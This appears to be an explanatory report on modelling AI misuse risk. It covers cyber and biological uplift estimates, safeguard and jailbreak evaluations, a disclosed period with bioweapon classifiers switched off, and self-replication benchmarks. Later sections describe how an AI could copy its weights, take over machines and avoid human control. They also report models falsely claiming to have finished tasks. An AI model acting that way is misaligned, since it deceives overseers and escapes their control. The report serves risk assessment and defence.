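Suppose an attack with agent A would cause 100 units of harm and one with agent B would cause 80. In a model where attackers have a fixed 70% chance of choosing A and a 30% chance of choosing B, expected harm is 94 units. A perfect defence against A then seems to reduce expected harm to 24, a fall of 74%. But attackers who always choose the most harmful option will switch from A to B, so harm will fall only from 100 to 80, or by 20%.

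Perfect adaptation is also an assumption. Real groups have habits and incomplete information, and the National Academies note that technology and resources limit their choices. The defence's actual benefit would probably lie between the two figures. An AI developer faces the same problem when it blocks help with one kind of weapon. Some users will turn to a different weapon or another company's model, so the developer cannot simply subtract the blocked weapon's share of past attacks from the total risk.

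### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

At a nuclear site, inspectors can list the equipment that attackers must destroy, and every attack path ends at that equipment. There is no such list for a general-purpose model, which might help one user attack a water company and another attack a hospital. A test built around the first target may reveal little about the second. The nuclear profile also describes one assault on one site, whereas a model can help many attackers at once.

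The owner of a nuclear plant also controls the site that would be attacked. After the failed inspection that GAO observed, the owner could demolish buildings, raise guard posts and move the vehicle barrier. An AI developer can limit who uses its model and what the model will help with, but the attack happens elsewhere, against defences that other people run. The developer also cannot stage a realistic exercise against all the police forces, hospitals and network administrators who might have to respond.

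The two tests also measure different things. In a force-on-force exercise, the NRC fixes the attacker's abilities and measures the defence. A capability assessment measures uplift, which is how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, so the threat profile specifies only the abilities the attacker starts with. A model that provides large uplift could make other organisations' threat profiles out of date, including those of nuclear sites. The IAEA already asks officials to consider credible capabilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated.

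The comparison fits best when the threat is theft of a model's weights. The developer has a known asset to protect, controls the buildings and networks around it, and can measure how quickly it responds to a mock intrusion. RAND's five levels of attacker could serve as the design basis threat.

For misuse of the model itself, the more useful lesson is about who writes the attacker profile. GAO worried that regulated companies had influenced a regulator's description of their attackers. It advised separating the people who assess the threat from those who would bear the cost, and setting explicit criteria for leaving an attacker out. AI developers have at least as much reason to follow this advice, because they write their own descriptions and pay for the safeguards that a stronger attacker would require. If they followed it, outside reviewers could check whether an attacker is missing because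 the evidence is weak or because the defence is expensive.

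## At which steps would help from AI matter most?

Security planners at a nuclear plant add up how long each barrier delays an attacker. Assessors of AI models more often want to know how likely an attacker is to get past each step at all, so they multiply probabilities instead. Suppose that a harm pathway has n steps, that the attacker must complete all of them, and that step i succeeds with probability pᵢ whatever happens at the others. The whole pathway then succeeds with probability

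P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An AI model that raises the probability of step i from pᵢ to qᵢ multiplies P by qᵢ/pᵢ. Because qᵢ cannot exceed 1, help at that step can multiply P by at most 1/pᵢ. A bottleneck is a step where pᵢ is low enough to make this maximum large.

If a pathway has five steps with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.7, the attacker completes it 13.6% of the time. A model that makes the first step certain raises this to only 15%, but a model that makes the third step certain raises it to 45%. Making all four of the other steps certain would raise it only to 30%. Even partial help at the bottleneck, raising the third step from 0.3 to 0.6, doubles the overall chance to 27%, which is more than perfect help at any other single step would achieve.

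If one step is impossible for the attacker, P is zero, and help at the other steps doesn't change that. When help removes a bottleneck, another step becomes the weakest, as the fifth does, at 0.7, once the third is certain. Making the fifth step certain too multiplies the overall chance by 1.43, the same factor as before, but the attacker now gains 19 percentage points (from 45% to 65%) instead of 6. A model that helps only at the fifth step could therefore become much more dangerous after another model, or a new commercial service, has solved the third.

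The simple product is only a starting point, because attackers can often retry a failed step, and people who are good at one step tend to be good at others.

### What the attacker lacks

A low probability of success means that a step is hard, but whether a model could make it easier depends on what is holding the attacker back.

Models can supply knowledge most easily, because people can write it down. Hands-on skill is harder to supply. A model can explain a technique and suggest why an attempt failed, but the attacker still has to practise, and experts disagree about how much good coaching would shorten the learning. A model cannot supply a controlled material, though it might help someone plan how to get it. It also cannot provide a budget, but it can do work that the attacker would otherwise have to pay for. The last limit is the willingness to attempt mass harm and to keep going for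 months. A model might affect this indirectly, because people are more likely to try something that looks achievable.

This reasoning supports Anthropic's decision to set nuclear and radiological weapons aside and concentrate on chemical and biological ones. If attackers cannot get the material, P stays close to zero even if a model makes every knowledge step certain to succeed. The argument is weaker for an attacker who already has the material, such as a state programme, and it depends on the assumption that a model cannot do much to help others get it. The radiological result in Amazon's uplift trial gives some reason to check that assumption, but it does not show that Anthropic was wrong, because nobody in the trial had to obtain anything.

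### The expensive stages of a cyberattack

Computer security has standard lists of the steps in an attack. The kill chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages: reconnaissance (studying the target), weaponisation (preparing malicious code), delivery, exploitation (using a flaw to get in), installation, command and control (staying in contact with the compromised machine) and actions on objectives (stealing, spying or destroying). MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of how real attackers behave, is more detailed, with 14 tactics, which are goals such as gaining initial access, and the techniques attackers use to achieve each one.

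*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses these lists to look for bottlenecks. It starts with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, across more than 20 countries. People had tried to use AI at every stage, for example to research targets, write more persuasive fraudulent emails and find sensitive documents in stolen data. These records show what attackers wanted from AI, but not whether it helped them.

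Using these records and others on past breaches, the researchers chose seven types of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. They were phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, two kinds of attack on websites, and attacks that exploit flaws known only to the attacker.

Their main argument is that more people could afford some attacks if AI did much of the work of finding unknown flaws. Finding one can take an expert months, so only well-funded groups have been able to afford these attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking the cost of a fixed "basket" of attacks, much as statisticians track inflation through the price of a basket of goods.

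The researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 major attacks since 2010. The experts estimated how many working days and how much money a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of resources |
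|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% (11% without one outlier, the SolarWinds espionage campaign) |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

The 10% threshold is low because the average share across seven stages is 14%, so a stage can cost less than average and still count as a bottleneck. The word "bottleneck" also overstates the possible savings. If a model made weaponisation free, the average attack would still cost 64% as much as before, and the same budget would cover about 1.6 attacks instead of one. A larger fall would require savings at several stages.

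Cost is also of little use for assessing attackers who cannot complete a stage however much they spend. The experts imagined a competent professional, but a novice might get stuck at a stage that a professional could complete cheaply. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on how likely each step is to succeed than on its cost, and suggests that likelihood may be the more useful measure across different kinds of risk.

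The choice of measure changes how one reads DeepMind's test results. Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks and allowed it up to 30 commands for each. It solved 11: both of the trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It often made simple errors in its commands or kept trying small variations on a generic approach. The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that AI was mainly adding speed and scale. These results are from early 2025, so they don't show what current models can do.

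The differences between skills are still informative. The model succeeded at 40% of the tasks on avoiding detection and hiding the attacker's identity, 30% of those on developing malware, 11% of those on gathering information and 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. Avoiding detection matters mostly during installation and command and control, which had the lowest costs in the expert survey, so by that measure the model was best where its help mattered least. But a single alarm can end an attack, so avoiding detection could be one of the most important skills on the list for raising the probability of success. Rodriguez and colleagues found that other evaluations often neglected it and concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities.

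### A lone attacker and an epidemic

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) follows one biological pathway through to an estimate of deaths. The threat actor is an individual or a group of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and the harm is an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, chose such attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference.

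He identifies three technical barriers: finding a virus that would spread, building it in a laboratory, and running the operation, which includes getting materials and avoiding detection. He considers the operation the easiest. Many of the experts he interviewed said that no single barrier stops every attempt, and that removing one would not make success certain.

His model multiplies six parameters:

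expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money. L is the share of them who could build a known virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who could also manage the operation. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. Righetti makes separate estimates for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else, then combines the three groups. He draws on past plots, comparisons with other crimes, interviews, and a survey of 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions).

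He then supposes that an AI model passes two tests. In a controlled trial, it lets an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates build a virus about as complex as influenza within three months. It also helps graduates write attack plans that national security judges score 7 out of 9 on average. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

Six biosecurity experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The table shows central estimates with 90% intervals in brackets, assuming no new safeguards.

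| Whose estimate | Annual chance of an epidemic, baseline | With AI help | Expected deaths per year, baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| The six experts alone | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

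The expected deaths average over many years in which nothing happens and a rare year in which a great many people die.

Righetti estimates that the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold. The main reason is that most of the newly capable people are graduates without doctorates, and he thinks they are much less likely to try than biologists with doctorates.

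Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumptions rather than directly from the two tests. He assumes that the model would double the laboratory success rate of people with doctorates, and that graduates would be twice as willing to try once success looked more likely. He expects better planning to roughly offset the lower natural ability of the people whom AI makes newly capable, so he leaves the operational success rate unchanged, and none of the increase comes from help with planning.

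Raising one parameter at a time has a limited effect. If only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their willingness to try rises, to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000 a year. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. A trial that measured only laboratory skill would not capture most of this increase.

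Persistence is another constraint. Righetti estimates that of the people who put in a month of work, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. Yet in the expert survey, 63% of the graduates' expected successes came from those willing to work for at least a year. To make a large difference, a model would have to make success possible within three to six months, because more people would be willing to work that long.

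Help with finding a virus would mainly affect how many people an epidemic kills. If a model could also design a virus that most judges thought comparable to COVID-19, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise only from 1.0% to 1.3%, but expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to about 50,000, mainly because Righetti assumes that the virus would be deadlier. Laboratory help matters more for whether an epidemic happens, so which step deserves the most testing depends on whether one is measuring the chance of an epidemic or the number of deaths.

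The reviewers' agreement with Righetti is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had read a draft of his reasoning before making their estimates. Even so, the six expert reviewers estimated a threefold rise in the chance of an epidemic, less than half his figure.

### Nine cyber scenarios

The research group SaferAI tried something similar for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, work in six steps. They choose scenarios, break each one into measurable factors, and estimate the baseline without AI. They then choose test scores that could indicate a change in those factors, ask experts how much each score would change them, and combine the answers by simulation. In each scenario,

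expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P × damage per successful attack

where P is the probability that one attempt succeeds. The nine scenarios range from amateurs who redirect invoice payments to a leading state's spies stealing weapons designs.

Murray and colleagues break P into ATT&CK tactics and estimate the chance of success at each, given success at the one before. Where an attacker can try several techniques, they allow for alternatives. For two independent techniques A and B,

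P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B)

Two techniques that each work 30% of the time give a 51% chance that at least one works. A difficult technique is therefore not much of a bottleneck if the attacker has another way to reach the same goal. The researchers saved effort by not asking experts about any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time, because perfecting such a step could raise P by at most 18% under the 1/pᵢ rule.

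The test scores came from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). Nine cybersecurity experts estimated what success on increasingly hard tasks would mean for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each expert gave 50 estimates with ranges, discussed them with the others, and revised them. This took so long that the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds for the other eight scenarios. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

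The AI systems of late 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The AI estimator's explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the averages, so part of the fall is probably an artefact of the method.

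The tactics that gained the most from AI help overall were initial access, execution (running malicious code) and impact (doing the damage, such as encrypting files). The detailed results add moving between machines and gaining higher permissions. The pattern was inconsistent, though, as initial access was among the largest contributors in many scenarios but contributed negatively in others. None of the four factors in the damage equation was the main driver in every scenario.

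These results seem to conflict with DeepMind's survey, in which preparing malicious code and studying the target took the most resources. Much of the difference could come from how Murray and colleagues assign success rates. They often set the rate for reconnaissance and preparation to 100%, reasoning that no attack starts without them. If AI helps someone write better malware, the benefit then appears at a later step, as a higher chance that the malware runs undetected. A test designer who read only the list of tactics that gained most might wrongly conclude that help with preparation doesn't matter.

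The AI-generated estimates are also probably too low. In the one scenario that both the AI and human experts assessed, the AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the AI's. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

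### How much can the numbers support?

Both projects can be criticized for turning guesses into precise numbers. In Righetti's review, some participants' 90% ranges for the same parameter did not overlap. He gave little weight to survey answers about how many people would attempt an attack because some seemed unreasonably high, so a different author could have reached a different total from the same survey. In the SaferAI study, one expert estimated that a factor would be one third as high with AI as in the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. No data directly link benchmark scores to success in real attacks, so the whole mapping depends on expert opinion.

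SaferAI replies that words such as "significant" hide the same guesses, while numbers show where experts disagree. Murray and colleagues add that numbers can be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses hardly change, it needs to be revised.

This works better for cybercrime, where attacks happen every day, than for epidemics. If the annual chance of a lone-attacker epidemic is 0.15%, the probability of a decade without one is 98.5%. If the annual chance is 1.0%, that probability is still 90%, so a decade without such an epidemic would barely help anyone decide between Righetti's two scenarios.

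The claim about disagreement holds up better. Righetti's breakdown shows that the evidence is fairly good on how many people have the relevant training and how deadly epidemics are, but poor on how many people would try and whether a known virus would spread. This is useful even to someone who rejects his total.

Choosing what to test also requires less precision than estimating total risk. In the five-step example, suppose experts put the third step's chance of success anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The overall chance of success then ranges from 9% to 27%, which may be too wide a range for deciding whether to release a model. But the third step is the least likely to succeed throughout that range, so the experts can agree to test it first. If their ranges for two steps overlapped, they would have a reason to test both.

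Testing can reduce only some of the uncertainty. A laboratory trial with novices could greatly improve the estimate of how many novices can build a virus. It would do very little to improve the estimate of how many trained biologists want to start an epidemic, and uncertainty about that number is one of the main reasons Righetti's intervals are so wide. He suggests that governments may be able to improve that estimate using information they do not publish.

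## Which defences does a threat model take for granted?

An attacker's chance of completing a step depends partly on who is trying to stop them. Righetti's estimate of how many people could manage a biological attack accounts for the police, because avoiding detection is part of the operation. His forecasts also assume that nobody adds new safeguards. A threat model needs to list such assumptions, because the same test score can indicate very different levels of risk depending on how strong the defences are.

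| Defence | Who runs it | How it enters the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, filters and account bans | The AI developer | More time for each useful answer, so some attackers give up |
| Checks on customers who buy materials or equipment | Suppliers | Lower chance of acquiring what the attack needs; higher cost of finding another source |
| Detection | Police, intelligence agencies, network defenders | Lower chance of finishing, especially in a long attempt |
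| Patching (fixing software flaws) | Software makers and system owners | Fewer open targets; higher cost of finding a new flaw |
| Medical and economic recovery | Hospitals, public health agencies, businesses with backups | Less damage from a successful attack |

These effects interact. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of being caught in each month of preparation. The chance of staying undetected for n months is 0.95ⁿ, which is 54% for a year and 86% for three months. A model that shortens the work from a year to three months therefore weakens the police as a defence, even if the attacker learns nothing new from it. Detection is also one reason Anthropic ranks chemical weapons below biological ones. It expects a chemical catastrophe to take many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to intervene.

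Assessors can also count a defence twice, once in the test score and again as a safeguard. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) includes filtering dangerous material out of training data among developers' safeguards. This filtering makes the model less capable, so the test score already reflects it, whereas a filter on the model's answers doesn't affect the score of a test run without it. Anthropic removed some data from Claude Opus 4.6's training set and thinks a sophisticated attacker with the model's weights could plausibly undo the effect by further training.

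### Leaving defences out, or trusting them completely

Suppose a model completes an attack on an undefended test network 40% of the time, and real defenders would stop four out of five of those attacks. The true success rate is 8%, so the test overstates the danger fivefold. If the assessor instead assumes that defenders stop 99% of the attacks, the estimate falls to 0.4%, a twentieth of the true rate. Any cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks) without active defenders can produce the first error. The second is harder to notice because it comes from an assumption rather than a test.

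Leaving the developer's safeguards out of a capability test shows what the model could do for someone who got past them, which is why Anthropic removed them in its biological uplift trial. The result is useful as an upper limit on the help available, but not as a forecast. To make a forecast, the developer has to test the safeguards separately and combine the two results.

### How long does an attacker need the model?

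Anthropic's February 2026 report combines them by assuming that an attack would be slow. The company expects that making a biological weapon would take months, and that a non-expert would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. A jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse) would have to keep working throughout that time.

Anthropic therefore prioritizes jailbreaks that work on almost any question in the field without making the answers worse. It worries less about ones that work briefly or reduce the quality of the answers. Its bug bounty pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and less for narrower ones.

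Anthropic had previously predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in five to ten. Suppose an attacker needs fresh advice on 30 separate days, each time after seeing the result of an experiment. This would take about 150 days if one day in five were usable, and about 300 if one in ten were. An attacker who needed only one long session would wait a week or so. By February, Anthropic knew of no such public jailbreak in the previous six months or more, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones its testers found privately.

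Anthropic acknowledges that it is unsure whether someone could get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. If so, the company argues that its safeguards would still reduce the risk, because they aim to block brief requests too and many jailbreaks seem to make the model less capable. But it would be less confident about how much they reduce it.

The uplift trial gives some support to both sides. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on their plans, compared with 25% for the control group, so two days' access can greatly improve a plan. But every participant made critical errors, which suggests that a beginner would have to come back for more help. The trial cannot show how often they would need it, because nobody had to carry out a plan.

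### A safeguard that was switched off

The February report also assumed that Anthropic's classifiers were running. These separate programs read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. According to a footnote, an outage in which harmful questions got answers would be somewhat worse than a universal jailbreak, but the company expected such outages to be rare.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had been off for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that could stop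 even the modestly equipped attackers in Anthropic's threat model for known weapons.

Multiplying the miss rates of several defences is valid only if they fail independently. If a classifier blocks 95% of dangerous requests and reviewers of the logs catch 90% of the rest, only 0.5% go unnoticed. But if one setting disables both, every dangerous request gets through unnoticed. Anthropic was already checking regularly that its classifiers blocked the same content on its own service and on two cloud platforms, but those checks did not reveal the gap. The company now says that it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February report.

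Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent in the affected period for misuse. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That argument relies on the sustained-help assumption again. The average contractor also had about 2,660 exchanges, so someone could have spread a long project over many short conversations. The search of every message is better evidence, but staff left hundreds of flagged red-teaming conversations unread, and Anthropic believes an attacker could probably have been hired as a red-teamer.

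Anthropic changed its rating of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low", which rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Anthropic also said that other gaps it doesn't know about now seem more likely.

### From a safeguard test to an estimate of misuse

A developer with safeguards running still needs a way to decide whether they are strong enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several partners, proposes a method. Its threat actor is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

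Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the pathway. The developer then pays a red team to get answers while the safeguards are running, and records how many hours each person needs. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds this time to the total.

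An "uplift model" then converts the delay into risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The developer calculates R twice, once with the safeguarded model available and once without any model. The difference is the uplift, in expected damage per year.

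Safeguards enter through p(t):

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who makes Q requests per week needs r/Q weeks to make r requests of an unprotected model. With safeguards, the attacker needs E(r) extra weeks to reach the same chance of success.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 attackers each have a 5% chance of success if they put in enough time and no chance otherwise. With an unprotected model, the work takes 12 weeks and 30% of attackers persist that long, so 15 succeed. Safeguards add another 12 weeks, and only 12% persist for the full 24, so six succeed. With no model, the work takes 40 weeks and 6% persist, so three succeed. The safeguards have cut the model's contribution from 12 successes to three without making the attack impossible for anyone.

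AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as a way to connect technical tests to deployment decisions. It does this better than reporting only that a red team needed, say, 40 hours, because it can be used to estimate whether 40 hours would deter anyone. The result is only as reliable as the estimates of a and f(t), which are as hard to make here as they were for Righetti. Clymer and colleagues describe their equation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

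They also admit that some of the method's assumptions are false, though they think developers can choose cautious values. One false assumption is that attackers would ask a safeguarded model the same questions in the same order. The method works poorly if a few answers are enough to cause great harm, if the harm could follow within days, or if there are too many routes to harm for any set of requests to represent them.

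Safeguards also change after release, so the red team has to keep testing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining a classifier to block far fewer harmless biology questions. The company checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful ones, but red-team hours measured against the old version might not apply to the new one.

Clymer and colleagues allow the developer a month to respond once tests show that risk is rising. In their example simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards, but the risk takes three months to cross the limit because attackers still have work to do. The safety case also depends on the safeguards staying in place, which they support partly by arguing that outsiders seem unlikely to remove them. At Anthropic, an internal setting left the safeguards off. Logging was off too, so the company had no routine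 signal to prompt a response.

### Defenders who adapt

The simplest threat models hold defences at today's level while AI makes attackers more capable. This is a reasonable starting point for the next few weeks, but defenders can also change their behaviour and use AI.

When a software flaw becomes public, security depends largely on whether organisations patch it before attackers can exploit it. Suppose attackers need ten days to exploit a new flaw and organisations need 15 days to patch it, which leaves them exposed for five days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 14 days. If AI also cuts patching time to three days, the exposure falls to two days, less than the original five. But if only half of organisations patch faster, the average exposure is eight days, and attackers can concentrate on the half that are still exposed for 14. New Zealand's NCSC, the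 government's cybersecurity agency, warns that AI is already leaving less time to patch and advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. The agency said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Their tools worked faster, more cheaply and more thoroughly than people without them, but gave the attackers no fundamentally new abilities.

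A test only for new abilities might therefore have found no uplift, even as attacks increased. In SaferAI's damage equation, AI can raise the number of attempts without changing each attempt's chance of success.

The finding shows that effective defences exist, but not that organisations use them. If they all did, most of these attacks would have failed. The finding also covers only attacks that the agency knew about. According to Martin, the current tools are "noisy" and easy to detect, and the NCSC warned that future ones might not be. A week later, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that progress in frontier models had changed the risk calculation for every organisation. An assessor should not assume that the November finding will hold for future AI-assisted attacks.

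### Should assessors count on society adapting?

Clymer and colleagues' equation can account for society's defences. Better treatment or backups would lower D, and stronger infrastructure would lower p(t) whether or not the attacker has AI. They note that a developer might argue that a model is safe on balance, despite some misuse, because it makes society more resilient. For example, a model that could find a software flaw for an attacker could also help the software's owner find and fix it first.

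This argument has some historical support. A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, describes similar fears in the 2000s about tools that automated hacking, such as Metasploit. Attackers used them, but serious defenders also adopted them to test their own systems. The commentary predicts the same for AI, after a period in which some organisations are exposed before they can respond. A forecast that left out defenders' adaptation would probably have overstated the lasting danger of the earlier tools.

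The strongest reply concerns that period of exposure, when defenders need more than access to the same model. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports the agency's warning that finding more flaws can make an organisation less secure if it has no process for fixing them. Britain is planning a national system of AI agents called Cyber Shield to find and fix weaknesses, but Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the agency expects "significant delivery challenges". Organisations are slow to adopt even defences that don't need AI. In RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, complains that far too many serious incidents still happen because basic protections are missing.

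The reply is more convincing for a decision about releasing a model now. An assessor can count the defences that likely targets already have, and treat planned defences as a separate, more optimistic scenario. The target matters because a large bank may patch within hours while a small water company may take months. A national average would describe neither, and attackers can choose to target the water company.

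There is even less reason to count on adaptation in biology. Anthropic finds it hard to see how AI-assisted countermeasures could outweigh AI-assisted risks there, though they might in cybersecurity. A biological attack may also come without warning, so defenders may have no smaller attacks to learn from first.

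## How is a pathway to harm divided into tests?

Test designers draw the pathway as a tree rather than a simple list of steps, because an attacker can often reach the same goal in more than one way. The harm is at the top, and each goal below it divides either into steps that are all required or into alternatives, any one of which is enough. Safety engineers use similar diagrams, called fault trees, to work back from an accident to its possible causes.

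### Required steps and alternatives

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) applies a modified fault tree to autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself across the internet without human help. The system needs four abilities, and it may have a choice of routes for the first two:

1. Obtain the model's weights, by copying them out of a protected system or by downloading them if they are public.
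2. Obtain resources, by paying for computing power or by taking over other people's machines.
3. Set up a working copy on the new machines.
4. Keep access to those machines and avoid coming back under human control.

A model cannot complete a pathway if it fails at a required step. When there are several ways to do a step, the model has to fail at all of them. If a model cannot copy its weights out of a well-defended server, that is strong evidence against replication when the weights exist only on that server, but almost no evidence when anyone can download them. The models that the institute tested all failed a simulated identity check like those banks use. They were good at cryptocurrency transactions, though, so they might have been able to pay for computing power without a bank.

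A designer can also mistake an alternative for a requirement. *Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks*, an earlier paper from the evaluation organisation METR, counted a system as capable of autonomous replication only if it could do everything on a list that included making money. That definition excludes a system that can take over machines for free but cannot earn anything. RepliBench avoids this by testing whether the system can get either money or computing power.

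Evaluators can also use the tree to decide which tests to run first. It makes sense to start with the hardest of the required steps, because failing any one of them blocks that branch. When the steps are alternatives, the easiest is a better place to start, since the others don't need testing if the model succeeds.

### From a step to a scored task

For each step at the bottom of the tree, the designer names the ability it requires and finds a safe task that exercises it. The designer then decides how to score the task, whom to compare the model with, and what score would matter. RepliBench includes these tasks:

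| Step | Ability | Safe task |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain weights | Getting files past security measures | Copy a set of weights between test servers, with protections of varying strength |
| Obtain resources | Opening an account with a computing provider | Sign up on a simulated site with simulated email and text-message checks |
| Set up copies | Installing a working AI agent | Deploy a copy on a test network, then see whether the copy can do the same |
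| Keep access | Managing many machines at once | Build a control system for a test network to a fixed specification |

RepliBench needs no human comparison because the AI system is the threat actor, but a test for misuse needs one that reflects what the assumed attacker could already do. Irregular says a threshold should be convenient to measure, closely tied to the threat model, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it. It also recommends testing abilities that would let an attack scale up, even if they are not bottlenecks. Irregular suggests that designers start with a minimal threat model and refine it as the tests develop, rather than finish the whole tree first.

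### What RepliBench found, and what came later

RepliBench has 65 tasks in 20 groups (a caption in the institute's summary gives 86 tasks). The institute tested seven models. The best had a pass@10 score above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks. Pass@10 is a generous measure, since a model that succeeds on 7% of independent attempts has at least a 50% chance of succeeding once or more in ten.

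The models were good at using providers' websites and choosing suitable machines, but they struggled to get past realistic protections on weights and to set up copies that would keep running. Some failures may not have reflected a lack of ability, because models sometimes claimed to have finished when they had done nothing, refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped parts that seemed unethical.

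The institute concluded that a model that could not do every task probably could not replicate, at least under the institute's account of how replication works. It did not claim that a model that passed every task could replicate.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Even so, the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computing resources, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* (2025).

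In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman tested a different branch of the tree in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They studied whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as TV boxes. Such a model could carry its weights along or download them again, and would run on the devices it had taken over, so it would not need to pass an identity check, which had been one of the main obstacles in RepliBench.

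One small model got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them, while GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. Critics quoted in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the experiments did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. The objection is fair, but the experiments still give a reason to add the branch to the tree and test it.

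### Phishing, from concern to estimate

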